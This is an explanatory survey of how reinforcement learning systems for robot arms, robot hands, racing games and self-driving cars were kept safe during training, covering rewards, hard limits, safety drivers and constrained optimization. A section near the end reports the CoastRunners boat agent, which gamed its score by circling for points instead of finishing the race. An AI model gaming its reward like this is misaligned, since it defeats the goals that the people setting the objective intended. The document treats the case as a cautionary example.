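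People replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night and at weekends. The arms could be left alone because hard limits on the workspace kept them from hitting their surroundings. These limits also affected the results, because small round objects sometimes rolled into corners where no policy could have picked them up without crossing the boundary. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 for each step taken.

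### A robot hand trained in simulation

A five-fingered hand has many more joints than a gripper and drops things constantly while it learns, so OpenAI trained its hand policies in simulation. Its 2018 system learned to turn a block to a requested orientation using about 100 years of simulated experience. On the real hand, it completed a median of 13 turns in a row.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) moved on to a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They varied the simulator's physics and appearance, as researchers had done for walking robots, but automated the process. Whenever the policy succeeded across the current range of a property such as cube size or friction, the software widened that range. The policy had a memory and showed signs of adjusting to the particular cube and hand in use.

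Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than 100,000 times QT-Opt's 800 hours, although the task was much harder. OpenAI tested the real hand ten times on a scramble of maximum difficulty. The hand solved the cube twice and got at least halfway six times. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network learned only to handle the cube. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When cameras had to measure those angles instead, the hand got halfway in two attempts out of ten and never finished.

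The reward penalized one kind of accident, dropping the cube. The hand gained 5 points for each completed turn or flip and lost 20 for each drop. One drop cancelled out four completed moves, but nothing limited the number of drops.

### Demonstrations and human corrections

Later work on physical robots mostly no longer trained from scratch. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, which begins with a few dozen demonstrations by a person steering the arm. The robot then practises on its own while the person watches and takes over when it gets into trouble. The program learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts, all of which are stored in its replay memory.

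The tasks included inserting a memory module into a circuit board, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower. Most took one to two and a half hours of training, after which the policies succeeded on nearly every test. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. People stepped in often early in training and hardly ever by the end.

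This is far less than QT-Opt's 800 hours, but QT-Opt learned to grasp unfamiliar objects, while each HIL-SERL policy learned one task in one place. The person also did part of the exploring by showing the robot where the slot was, so it didn't have to find it by luck, and by correcting it when it reached a bad position, which avoided a full reset.

HIL-SERL also limited the force its arms could apply. The low-level controller acts like a spring pulling the arm toward a target position set by the policy, and it limits how far that target can be from the arm's actual position. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a maximum gap of 1 centimetre, for example, the spring pulls with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The policy can then set a target inside the table without driving the arm through it.

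Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, applied the idea to a general-purpose model in *π*0.6* (2025). A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Companies usually train such models by imitation. In RECAP, the company's method, robots attempt a task on their own while people correct some of their mistakes. A second network estimates how well each attempt is going, and these estimates give an advantage for each action, as in the policy gradient methods used for walking. The model then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action labelled by its advantage. When the model runs, the software prompts it to produce actions that match the better label.

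The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine, and the company reported running the espresso task for 13 hours. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled completions per hour and roughly halved failures. Halving failures can double completions by itself only if the robot had been failing at least two-thirds of the time, so the robots probably also became faster. The company made these measurements itself, and the robots still made mistakes while they practised.

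By 2026 researchers were also comparing how much human help different methods needed. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tested a new method against HIL-SERL on five tasks, including precision assembly and handling deformable objects, starting each task with 20 demonstrations. It measured success rate, efficiency and how much people intervened. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several systems that combine human corrections with vision-language-action models. One of them, HAPO, uses the corrections to steer a model away from unsatisfactory motions. The paper criticizes such systems for using reinforcement learning to teach the whole task, including the easy parts, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the camera sees.

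### Where the limits were

| Work | What the reward or cost measured | What limited damage during training |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, PR2 tasks | Distance to target, effort, wrist speed for the bottle | Cautious first controllers, small updates, no untrained network on the robot |
| Levine and colleagues, grasping | Grasp success | Light arms, yielding grippers, sloped bins |
| Gu and colleagues | Distance to handle, door position, effort | Limits on joint speed, joint range and gripper position |
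| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Grasp success, time | Hard workspace limits |
| Akkaya and colleagues | Progress, completed moves, drops | Training in simulation |
| Luo and colleagues | Task success | Limited contact force, human takeover |
| *π*0.6* | Task success, time | Human corrections |

Engineers working on real arms restricted what the arms could try. Gu and colleagues are the clearest exception to the claim in Constrained Policy Optimization, since they published explicit limits on exploration the year before. But their reward did not include the limits, and none of these projects gave the learner a separate cost with a cap on it. OpenAI's penalty for drops comes closest to putting an accident into the objective. The PR2's penalty on torque discourages violent movements, but a gentle movement can also knock a bottle off a table.

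Keeping safety outside the objective works well when the danger depends on the arm's position or speed, but less well when it depends on what the arm is touching, which is why the door task needed extra rules. QT-Opt's reward would be the same for an egg lifted whole and an egg crushed in the gripper, as long as the gripper lifted enough of it. The learned policy may also depend on the safeguard. An arm trained inside a sphere was not penalized for pushing against the boundary, so if engineers later remove the sphere, nothing in its training would keep it within that space.

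## Driving: from simulated tracks to real roads

A car is heavier and faster than a robot arm, and nobody can fence off the public roads it will eventually use. The first neural networks to steer real cars learned by copying examples of good driving. Researchers have since trained a few real cars by trial and error, slowly and away from traffic, but most such training happens in simulators.

### Copying a good driver

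In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network for steering a van. It took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and output a steering direction. Nvidia's 2016 system used a much larger convolutional network to turn images from a front camera into steering commands. Both learned by supervised training on road images labelled with the correct steering. ALVINN's first images came from a road simulator, while Nvidia recorded people driving. Neither system used reinforcement learning, since neither received a reward or learned by trial and error.

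A network that imitates human drivers can learn without crashing. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain little about how to recover. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car drifts into a position the human driver was never in, where the network's next output is less reliable. The errors can build up until the car leaves the road.

At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that plain imitation could not handle complex driving situations, even with 30 million examples of expert driving. They altered some of the recordings to create collisions and departures from the road, and penalised the network for these during training. The resulting model drove a real car, and its training involved no trial and error.

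### Early trial and error, on a GPS path and in TORCS

In 2007, Martin Riedmiller and two colleagues taught a real car to steer in under 20 minutes using neural fitted Q-iteration, a method of his that predates DQN. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes their task as following a GPS path in an area without obstacles, with a reward based on how far the car strayed from the path. The car did not have to interpret camera images.

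Much of the work that followed used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. In 2013 Jan Koutník and colleagues evolved networks with more than a million weights to drive in TORCS from images, repeatedly varying the ones that drove best. Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG in TORCS in 2015, rewarding the agent for speed along the track and subtracting 1 for a collision. The agent learned to complete a lap in some training runs but never learned to drive sensibly in others. In 2016 DeepMind's A3C, which trains one policy from many copies of the agent running at once, reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score after about 12 hours.

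A crash in TORCS lost the agent only points and time. The simulator could also provide the car's exact angle to the lane, which, as Kendall and colleagues point out, is not available as a reward signal on a real road.

### Learning to Drive in a Day

Kendall and colleagues, at the British company Wayve, trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kilograms, to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They presented this work as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The network received images from one roof camera and the car's speed and steering angle. It output a steering angle and a target speed. Ordinary control software then adjusted the throttle to match that speed.

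The car learned with DDPG, the actor-critic method from the walking experiments. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or when the car went faster than 10 km/h. The total reward therefore increased with the distance the car drove before the driver took over.

The reward did not measure danger. A takeover lowered the score only because it stopped the car from collecting more reward, and the discount factor of 0.9 kept that loss small. At a steady speed, all future reward is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times the reward from one step, so a takeover could remove at most about ten steps' worth of reward. The loss would be the same whether the driver had taken over to avoid a ditch or a pedestrian.

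To explore, the software added noise to the policy's commands:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σε

Here x is the noise, μ is the value it drifts back to, and ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve at each step. In the simulator, the researchers used θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. With μ = 0, a steering disturbance of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 at the next step, plus a new random push with a standard deviation of 0.4. That push is large for a steering range of −1 to 1. The researchers adjusted the noise for the real car, and describe a direct trade-off between its usefulness and the safety driver's comfort. Larger noise exposes the car to more situations but makes the car harder for the driver to anticipate.

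The safety driver also started each training or test run and drove the car back to the middle of the lane afterwards. Returning the car took about ten seconds, while training took about 25. If an episode ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road, the safety driver could cancel it and restore the network to its earlier state.

The team tested a network that learned directly from the image's pixels and one that learned from a version compressed by an autoencoder. The autoencoder's training began with five episodes of random driving.

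| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 |
| Trained from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 143.2 |
| Trained from compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | no takeover |

The car using the compressed image drove the whole 250-metre route without help. It had covered only 195.5 metres in training, so it had not practised on at least 54 metres of the road. This suggests it had learned something about following a lane rather than memorising the route. However, Kendall and colleagues report only the best performance for each method, on one short road with no traffic. Henderson and colleagues found large differences between training runs in simulated walkers, so a single best result is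 weak evidence of how reliably the method works.

The short training time also excludes earlier work in simulation. The researchers had built a simulator of country roads and used it to choose the learning rates, the amount of noise and the rule for ending an episode. The real car started with an untrained policy but used these settings. In the simulator, a cautious rule that ended episodes early, when the car began to go wrong, produced a better policy.

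Kendall and colleagues noted that the reward would become less informative as the car improved, because takeovers would become rarer. They also expected that a car rewarded for driving without takeovers might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic.

### FastRLAP: a car small enough to crash

The Twizy's driver took over before the car could hit anything, but in *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) let a car collide and carry on. Their radio-controlled car, one-tenth the size of a real one, learned to race around indoor and outdoor courses using a camera. The reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint, minus penalties for collisions and for getting stuck. If the car moved less than half a metre in three seconds, a script reversed it a short distance at a random steering angle, and practice resumed without anyone touching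 it.

Before the car began learning, the Berkeley team pretrained its image-processing layers on recordings from a different, slower robot, and a person drove one slow lap of each course. On a small indoor course, that lap took 17 seconds. The car needed 117 seconds to complete its first lap, but its best lap took 10.9 seconds, slightly faster than the 11.1 seconds a person took when steering from the car's camera view. A person steering while watching the car from outside took 7.3 seconds. In the last five laps, the median number of collisions was zero on the small course and three on a larger course with a slippery floor.

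On the small course, a version of the system that received the car's estimated position instead of images drove more slowly than the version with images, and still had a median of three collisions at the end. Stachowicz and colleagues suggest that a car without images has to hit each object to learn where it is, while a car with a camera can recognise obstacles it has never touched. Better perception can therefore reduce the number of harmful trials, even without a rule against them.

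The team did set one firm limit for safety, capping the car's speed at 3.5 metres per second indoors and 4.5 outdoors, although it could mechanically reach nearly 30. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the outdoor cap reduced the maximum crash energy by a factor of about 44. Collisions would not be an acceptable way to practise with a full-sized car in traffic at any useful speed.

### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

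A driving policy that has an accident once in a thousand manoeuvres would be unacceptable on public roads, yet the other 999 manoeuvres contain no accident to learn from. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) showed how such rare accidents affect an objective based on expected reward. Amnon Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

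Suppose a car is practising overtaking. It receives a reward between −1 and 1 for an attempt without an accident, depending on how well it goes, and a reward of −r for an accident. If the probability of an accident is p, accidents lower the expected reward by p × r.

A cautious policy might complete 80% of its overtakes safely, while a reckless one completes 90% but crashes once in 1,000 attempts. A completed overtake earns 1, an abandoned one earns 0, and a crash incurs a penalty of r. With r = 50, the cautious policy averages 0.80 and the reckless one 0.90 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.85, so training favors the reckless policy. With r = 1,000, the reckless policy averages −0.10, so training favors the cautious one. The penalty has to be around 1/p for accidents with probability p to affect the choice, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it should be much larger.

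Such a penalty makes the reward extremely variable. The variance, which measures its spread, is approximately p × r². Setting r = 1/p gives

p × (1/p)² = 1/p

If the probability of an accident is one in a billion, the penalty must be about a billion, and the squared reward also averages about a billion. The reward's standard deviation is the square root of that, about 31,600, while the rewards for the best and worst accident-free overtakes differ by only 2. Even after a billion attempts, the estimated average reward would typically be off by about 1.

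A billion attempts would contain only one accident on average. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, a merging task, each attempt lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion would take nearly 800 years of continuous driving. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as policy gradient methods do to compute the advantage, does not solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

The calculation assumes that the learner gets no warning before an accident. If the reward falls as the gap to another car narrows, the learner gets information from every close pass. A simulator can also start many attempts just before a dangerous merge. Either method can reduce the practice needed. But the policy still maximises an average, so, like the walker on the cliff path, it may run a small risk of a crash.

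Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed taking safety out of the learned part of the system. A network chooses "Desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then looks for the path that best fits these aims under hard constraints. The path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time.

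The planner scores how well a path fits each aim. If the network has chosen to give way, the car should reach the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other car. The planner charges a cost of

max(0, 0.5 − delay)

where the delay is measured in seconds. Arriving 0.2 seconds after the other car costs 0.3, and arriving 0.5 seconds after it costs nothing. The planner can trade this cost against speed or position, but it may never trade away the hard constraints. A network that makes a poor choice might leave the car stuck behind a lorry, and the planner should still keep it from pulling out into traffic.

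This protection depends on the planner's information. If the sensors miss a cyclist, or another driver does something the software did not predict, a path can satisfy every constraint and still end in a collision. The researchers demonstrated the design in a proprietary simulator, on a stretch of road where traffic from both sides has to merge across. They called this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment and reported no accident rate.

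### Gran Turismo Sophy and the cost of a collision

Sony's racing program, GT Sophy, had a milder accident problem. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained it to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation 4 game. The game gave the program a map of the track and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but no screen images. GT Sophy chose steering and acceleration ten times a second.

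The game runs only in real time, so the team used 10 to 20 consoles with up to 20 cars on each. GT Sophy learned to get around a track in a few hours and beat 95% of the human players in the reference data within a day or two. It then trained for nine or more days, driving for over 45,000 hours, to save further tenths of a second. In October 2021, four GT Sophy cars raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers and scored 104 points over three races to the human team's 52.

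The researchers trained GT Sophy with a variant of soft actor-critic. The reward included progress around the track and gains on opponents, with penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall and losing grip. Penalties for hitting other cars were difficult to design because human stewards consider the context when they judge who is to blame for a collision. When the researchers tried to penalise only the collisions that were GT Sophy's fault, test drivers and stewards found its driving much too aggressive. For the final races, they penalised every collision it was involved in, with extra penalties for those likely to be unacceptable.

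Plain self-play also failed here. People sometimes brake slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy would, and a program that has raced only against copies of itself runs into them. In Go, an opponent's poor move helps the player, but in racing it can get the player penalised. The team therefore added older versions of the program and the game's slower built-in drivers as training opponents. They also set up situations that rarely arise by chance, such as overtaking from an opponent's slipstream, so that GT Sophy could practise them often.

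### Adding rewards to human driving data

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, split into 10-second segments. In a simulator, the policy controlled one car while every other vehicle and pedestrian repeated its recorded movements. The training objective was

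expected return + λ × (how closely the policy matches the human's actions)

with λ setting the weight on imitation. The reward dealt only with collisions and leaving the road, because imitation was supposed to teach everything else. For collisions it was min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. A car 0.4 metres away from another receives −0.6, and a car more than a metre away receives 0.

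The researchers trained the policies on the 10% of segments that a separate model rated most likely to end in a collision or near miss. A test segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
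| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Reward and imitation together | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments, that imitation method failed slightly less often than the combined one, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. The combined method also drove less far, which may explain some of its safety. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

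The simulator may have been unfair to the combined method. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each of the two leading methods. In 15 of the combined method's failures, a recorded vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the original recording and the other vehicle could not react. This happened in only six of the imitation method's failures.

Lu and colleagues also compared their gradual collision penalty with one that gave −1 for a collision or road departure and 0 otherwise. The gradual penalty led to fewer failures, which supports the idea that near misses can provide some of the information that accidents are too rare to provide. Both penalties were part of the reward, and they listed enforcing safety as an explicit constraint under future work.

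### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

Apple researchers used no human driving data and relied instead on large amounts of simulated practice. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built GIGAFLOW, a simulator that produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres.

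The run contained about 12 billion 25-second stretches, each the length of an attempt in the calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. An accident with a one-in-a-billion chance per stretch would occur about 12 times. Simulation on this scale can therefore produce events that no test fleet would have time to encounter, if the simulator includes their causes.

One network with six million parameters, trained with PPO, controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 in each simulated world. Each agent received rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights on these terms differed between agents, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. An agent could not see the weights of those around it, so it had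 to learn to cope with dangerous drivers. Deliberately putting such drivers on a real road for training would be unacceptably dangerous.

Most driving is uneventful, and the value network predicts it so well that the advantage is close to zero. The software discarded up to 80% of these samples and trained on the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. Some skills still took a lot of training. In a test where several lanes had to merge into one, agents in the farthest lane still sometimes failed after about 3 million kilometres, but all of them merged reliably by about 90 million.

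Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined its collisions on two of them.

| | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,118 | 44,097 |
| Collisions | 15 | 187 |
| Collisions the researchers judged to be the policy's fault and avoidable | 0 | 5 |

The developers blamed most of the other collisions on the benchmarks. Many scenarios began with two road users already overlapping, and some simulated vehicles swerved straight into the car. These are the developers' own judgements, although they published videos of every collision.

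In a longer test within GIGAFLOW, the policy drove over 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Human drivers in the United States have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, according to the paper, but this comparison does not show that the policy is safer than people, because the researchers reduced the simulated noise for the test and set every driver to prioritise safety. The other drivers were also all copies of the same policy, whereas a car on a real road encounters unfamiliar drivers.

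The simulator supplied the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles, along with points marking the lanes and road edges, so the policy never had to find anything in a camera image either. *Pictura* (2026) objects that few if any on-board sensors can supply such information. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps and gave its agents uniform dynamics. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and they make no claim about how the policy would perform in a physical car.

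Researchers have since worked on several of these gaps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies by self-play from simulated camera views, but it uses DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations the learner encounters. Agents trained only with each other may develop habits that human drivers find unpredictable, so *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for behaving like a model of human driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach in other software, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance. The team had changed the training process, so this does not refute the original result, but it does show that the result is not easy to repeat.

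### Reinforcement learning in road vehicles in 2025 and 2026

The role of reinforcement learning on public roads is hard to establish because a company can publish a method without revealing whether its vehicles use it. Lu and colleagues tested their method only in simulation and did not claim that Waymo's cars ran it. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia researchers described a model that reasons in words about a traffic scene and then plans a path. They trained it first on examples, then with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and make the path consistent with that reasoning. They also tested the model in a car on city streets, but it was a research system.

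PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a commercial product more directly, the company's SuperDrive system for autonomous lorries. SuperDrive starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. PlusAI then trains simulated drivers by self-play on motorways and local streets, and uses the resulting traffic to create difficult merges, cut-ins and near misses for SuperDrive to learn from. To make conflicts more common, it might tell 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once.

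The article is promotional and does not make clear how much of SuperDrive's own policy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from examples that the simulated drivers generate. PlusAI says the system's safety is "moving beyond human capability" but gives no crash or takeover figures.

On the lorry, SuperDrive's planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks that they avoid collisions and meet other basic safety requirements before the vehicle follows one. Like the planner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed ten years earlier, Guardrails is meant to keep the vehicle safe even when the learned policy makes a bad choice. The simulated drivers can crash as often as training requires, but on the road Guardrails has to catch any dangerous behaviour that remains.

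## What "free to explore any behaviour" means, and which systems it describes

GIGAFLOW's simulated cars could crash as often as training required, while a person in the Twizy took over before the car hit anything. Neither learning algorithm contained a limit on crashes, so whether exploration was "free" depends on whether the word describes the algorithm alone or the whole experiment, including the people and equipment.

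Achiam and colleagues are more precise in their abstract than in their introduction. The abstract says that recent policy search algorithms, such as TRPO and DDPG, "do not consider the constrained setting". This claim about algorithms is easier to defend than the claim that agents could do anything at all.

### A definition

Exploration is unconstrained if, throughout training, nobody forbids or limits any behaviour because it does harm, and reward alone determines what the program learns.

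An ordinary learner may choose any policy its network can represent. A constrained learner may choose only among policies that satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C(π) is the expected total cost, calculated like the return but from a separate cost signal, and d is the limit. If each fall has a cost of 1 and d = 0.01, an acceptable walker falls at most once in 100 walks on average.

This condition applies to the policy that training finally produces. For exploration to be safe, every policy that acts during training has to satisfy it too:

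J_C(πₖ) ≤ d for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The condition is demanding because it applies even to π₀, the policy before any learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that the standard mathematics of constrained problems defines which policies are acceptable, but not how to stay within the limits while learning. Their paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 for testing safety during learning.

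Even a limit that holds throughout training may allow much harm, because it applies to an average. Suppose the walker never falls on dry days but always falls on icy ones, and one day in 100 is icy. She meets the limit of 0.01 exactly. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes limiting the expected cost from every situation the policy can reach. The walker's expected cost on an icy day is 1, so she would violate this stricter limit.

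As on the cliff path, a penalty in the reward is not a limit. GT Sophy's reward penalised collisions but set no maximum number of them. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes how hard it is to choose a collision penalty, since a low one can produce reckless movement and a high one can discourage the agent from exploring. Limits that serve some other purpose, such as TRPO's limit on the size of each update, also don't count as limits on what the agent may try.

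### Harm in training and harm in use

Learning a policy can cause a great deal of harm even if the final policy causes none. Suppose the walker falls on half of her first 1,000 walks and never again in the next 9,000. Her final policy meets the limit of one fall per 100 walks, but she averaged five per 100 over the whole of training.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting this average, the total cost divided by the number of training steps, alongside the cost of the final policy. They acknowledge that the measure has a weakness. If the walker continues to 100,000 walks without another fall, her average drops to 0.5 per 100 and she appears to have respected the limit, even though she still fell 500 times.

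The reverse can happen too, as when a network that learned to drive from recordings steers a car off the road.

The distinction does not hold for an agent that never stops learning. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN on a deliberately simple task. A player on a slope earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far. The network quickly learned to turn back before the edge. With further training, though, it kept reverting to always moving uphill, and the rate of falls levelled off instead of declining to zero. Lipton and colleagues argue that a policy that avoids the edge stops producing examples of falls, so the network gradually forgets what happens there.

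### The boat that circled for points

A badly specified reward is a separate problem, and the usual example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers there assumed a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop so that they had just reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

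DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps toward a goal. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning it rewards only changes in some measure of progress. If the boat gained one point for each metre it moved forward along the course and lost one for each metre it moved back, driving in a full circle would score zero (ignoring discounting). In OpenAI's account, however, the points were part of the game, so the researchers' mistake was to trust an existing score.

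The program discovered the lagoon because it was free to explore, and stayed there because of the reward. If OpenAI had rewarded only finishing the race, the boat would still have rammed others while it learned to steer. If OpenAI had limited collisions without improving the reward, the boat might still have circled the lagoon, but with fewer collisions.

The two problems overlap in one respect, because somebody has to specify the constraints as well. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem elsewhere. They conjecture in reply that a rule against striking people should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one product, because the rule applies whatever a robot is building.

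### Resets and unlimited practice

Two other common assumptions concern what happens after a mistake and how much practice the agent gets. Neither is the same as free exploration.

A reset does not always undo the harm. A robot that hits someone can return its arm to the starting position, but the person is still hurt. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a general definition of safety because it also forbids useful actions that cannot be undone, such as gluing two parts together.

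Resets can also remove a reason for caution. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the widely used software library of that name, gives the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the episode ends for good at the finish line, the value of everything afterwards is zero, so the car may cross the line heading for a wall. If the software instead treats the finish as an arbitrary time limit, the learner estimates the reward it would have earned by driving on, so it drives more safely near the end and loses some time.

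A method that needs fewer trials will generally cause fewer accidents. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) write in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* that learning a policy can require "experiencing millions of unsafe actions". But even though the Twizy needed only 11 episodes for its best result, a serious crash in any one of them would have been unacceptable.

### Four hard cases

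A Go program that may play only legal moves still explores without constraint, because the rules of Go determine which moves exist and an illegal move harms nobody. Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for Gymnasium's main component, defines an agent's action space as its valid actions, and any learner has to choose from some such set. Pham and colleagues use "unconstrained" in the same sense. The unconstrained agent in their maze task can still move only a certain distance per step, and the constraint is the further restriction that keeps it from hitting a wall.

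Whether a robot arm with torque limits is free to explore any behaviour depends on why the limits are there. If a motor can produce at most 50 newton-metres, that is a fact about the arm, like the legal moves in Go. If an engineer caps the same motor at 20 so that it cannot break someone's fingers, the engineer has constrained exploration. This distinction is hard to apply because the learning program receives a range of permitted torques either way, and the code may be identical. FastRLAP is a clear case of constrained exploration because its car could go several times faster than the researchers allowed. A cap of this kind reduces the damage from each collision but does not limit the number of collisions.

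In the Twizy, the safety driver, not DDPG, constrained exploration. Nothing in the algorithm capped the number of takeovers, and without the driver it would have continued into a ditch or a pedestrian. The claim in the abstract of Constrained Policy Optimization is therefore true of the Twizy, even though the car was not "free to explore any behavior".

DeepMind's Atari agent was unconstrained. Training episodes ended at each lost life, but DeepMind set no maximum number of deaths. Lipton and colleagues went further with Seaquest, labelling each lost life a catastrophe and training a second network to predict when one was near. That prediction lowered the program's estimate of the move's value. Lost lives now counted as harm, but the program was only penalised and had no limit on how many times it could die.

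### The landmarks side by side

The last column lists limits that people set to prevent harm, wherever they put them. Penalties in the reward appear in brackets.

| System | Input | Place of training | Experience | Cost of a failure | Limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Pixels | Atari emulator | 200 million frames per game | A lost life | None |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Encoded board | Go software | 160,000 human games, about 31 million of self-play | A lost game | None |
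| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Encoded board | Go software | 4.9 million games, then 29 million in a longer run | A lost game | None |
| DDPG's walking bodies | Joint readings or pixels, in separate runs | Simulator | Usually under 2.5 million steps per task | A simulated fall | None |
| GAE biped | Joint and body readings | Simulator | 50 million steps, or 5.8 days | A simulated fall | None (hard impacts) |
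| PR2 arm | Pixels and joint readings | Real robot | 156 to 288 attempts per task | Damage to the arm or objects | Cautious first controllers, small updates |
| QT-Opt arms | Pixels and gripper status | Real robots | About 608,000 grasps | A dropped object or a collision | Workspace boundaries |
| OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand | Encoded state | Simulator | About 13,000 years | A simulated drop | None (drops) |
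| Wayve's Twizy | Pixels, speed and steering angle | Private road | 11 to 35 episodes | A crash with a person on board | Safety driver, 10 km/h |
| GT Sophy | Encoded state | Video game | Over 45,000 hours | Lost time or a race penalty | None (collisions) |
| GIGAFLOW | Encoded state | Simulator | 1.6 billion km | A simulated crash | None (collisions) |

People sometimes summarise these systems as having learned "from raw sensory input, ignoring safety". The "raw sensory input" part goes back to DQN. Mnih and colleagues opened their 2013 paper by calling control from high-dimensional inputs such as vision a long-standing challenge.

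Both halves of the summary are true of DQN and of the DDPG runs that used images. AlphaGo, the biped, GT Sophy and GIGAFLOW trained without limits but received an encoded state. The PR2, the QT-Opt arms and the Twizy had cameras, but people restricted what the machines could do. Every system in the table that learned on real hardware had some protection.

"Ignoring" is also a harsh word for training in an emulator, where there was nothing to protect. It would be fairer to say that the learning algorithms contained no limit on harm, but researchers ran them either where harm was impossible or with their own safeguards.

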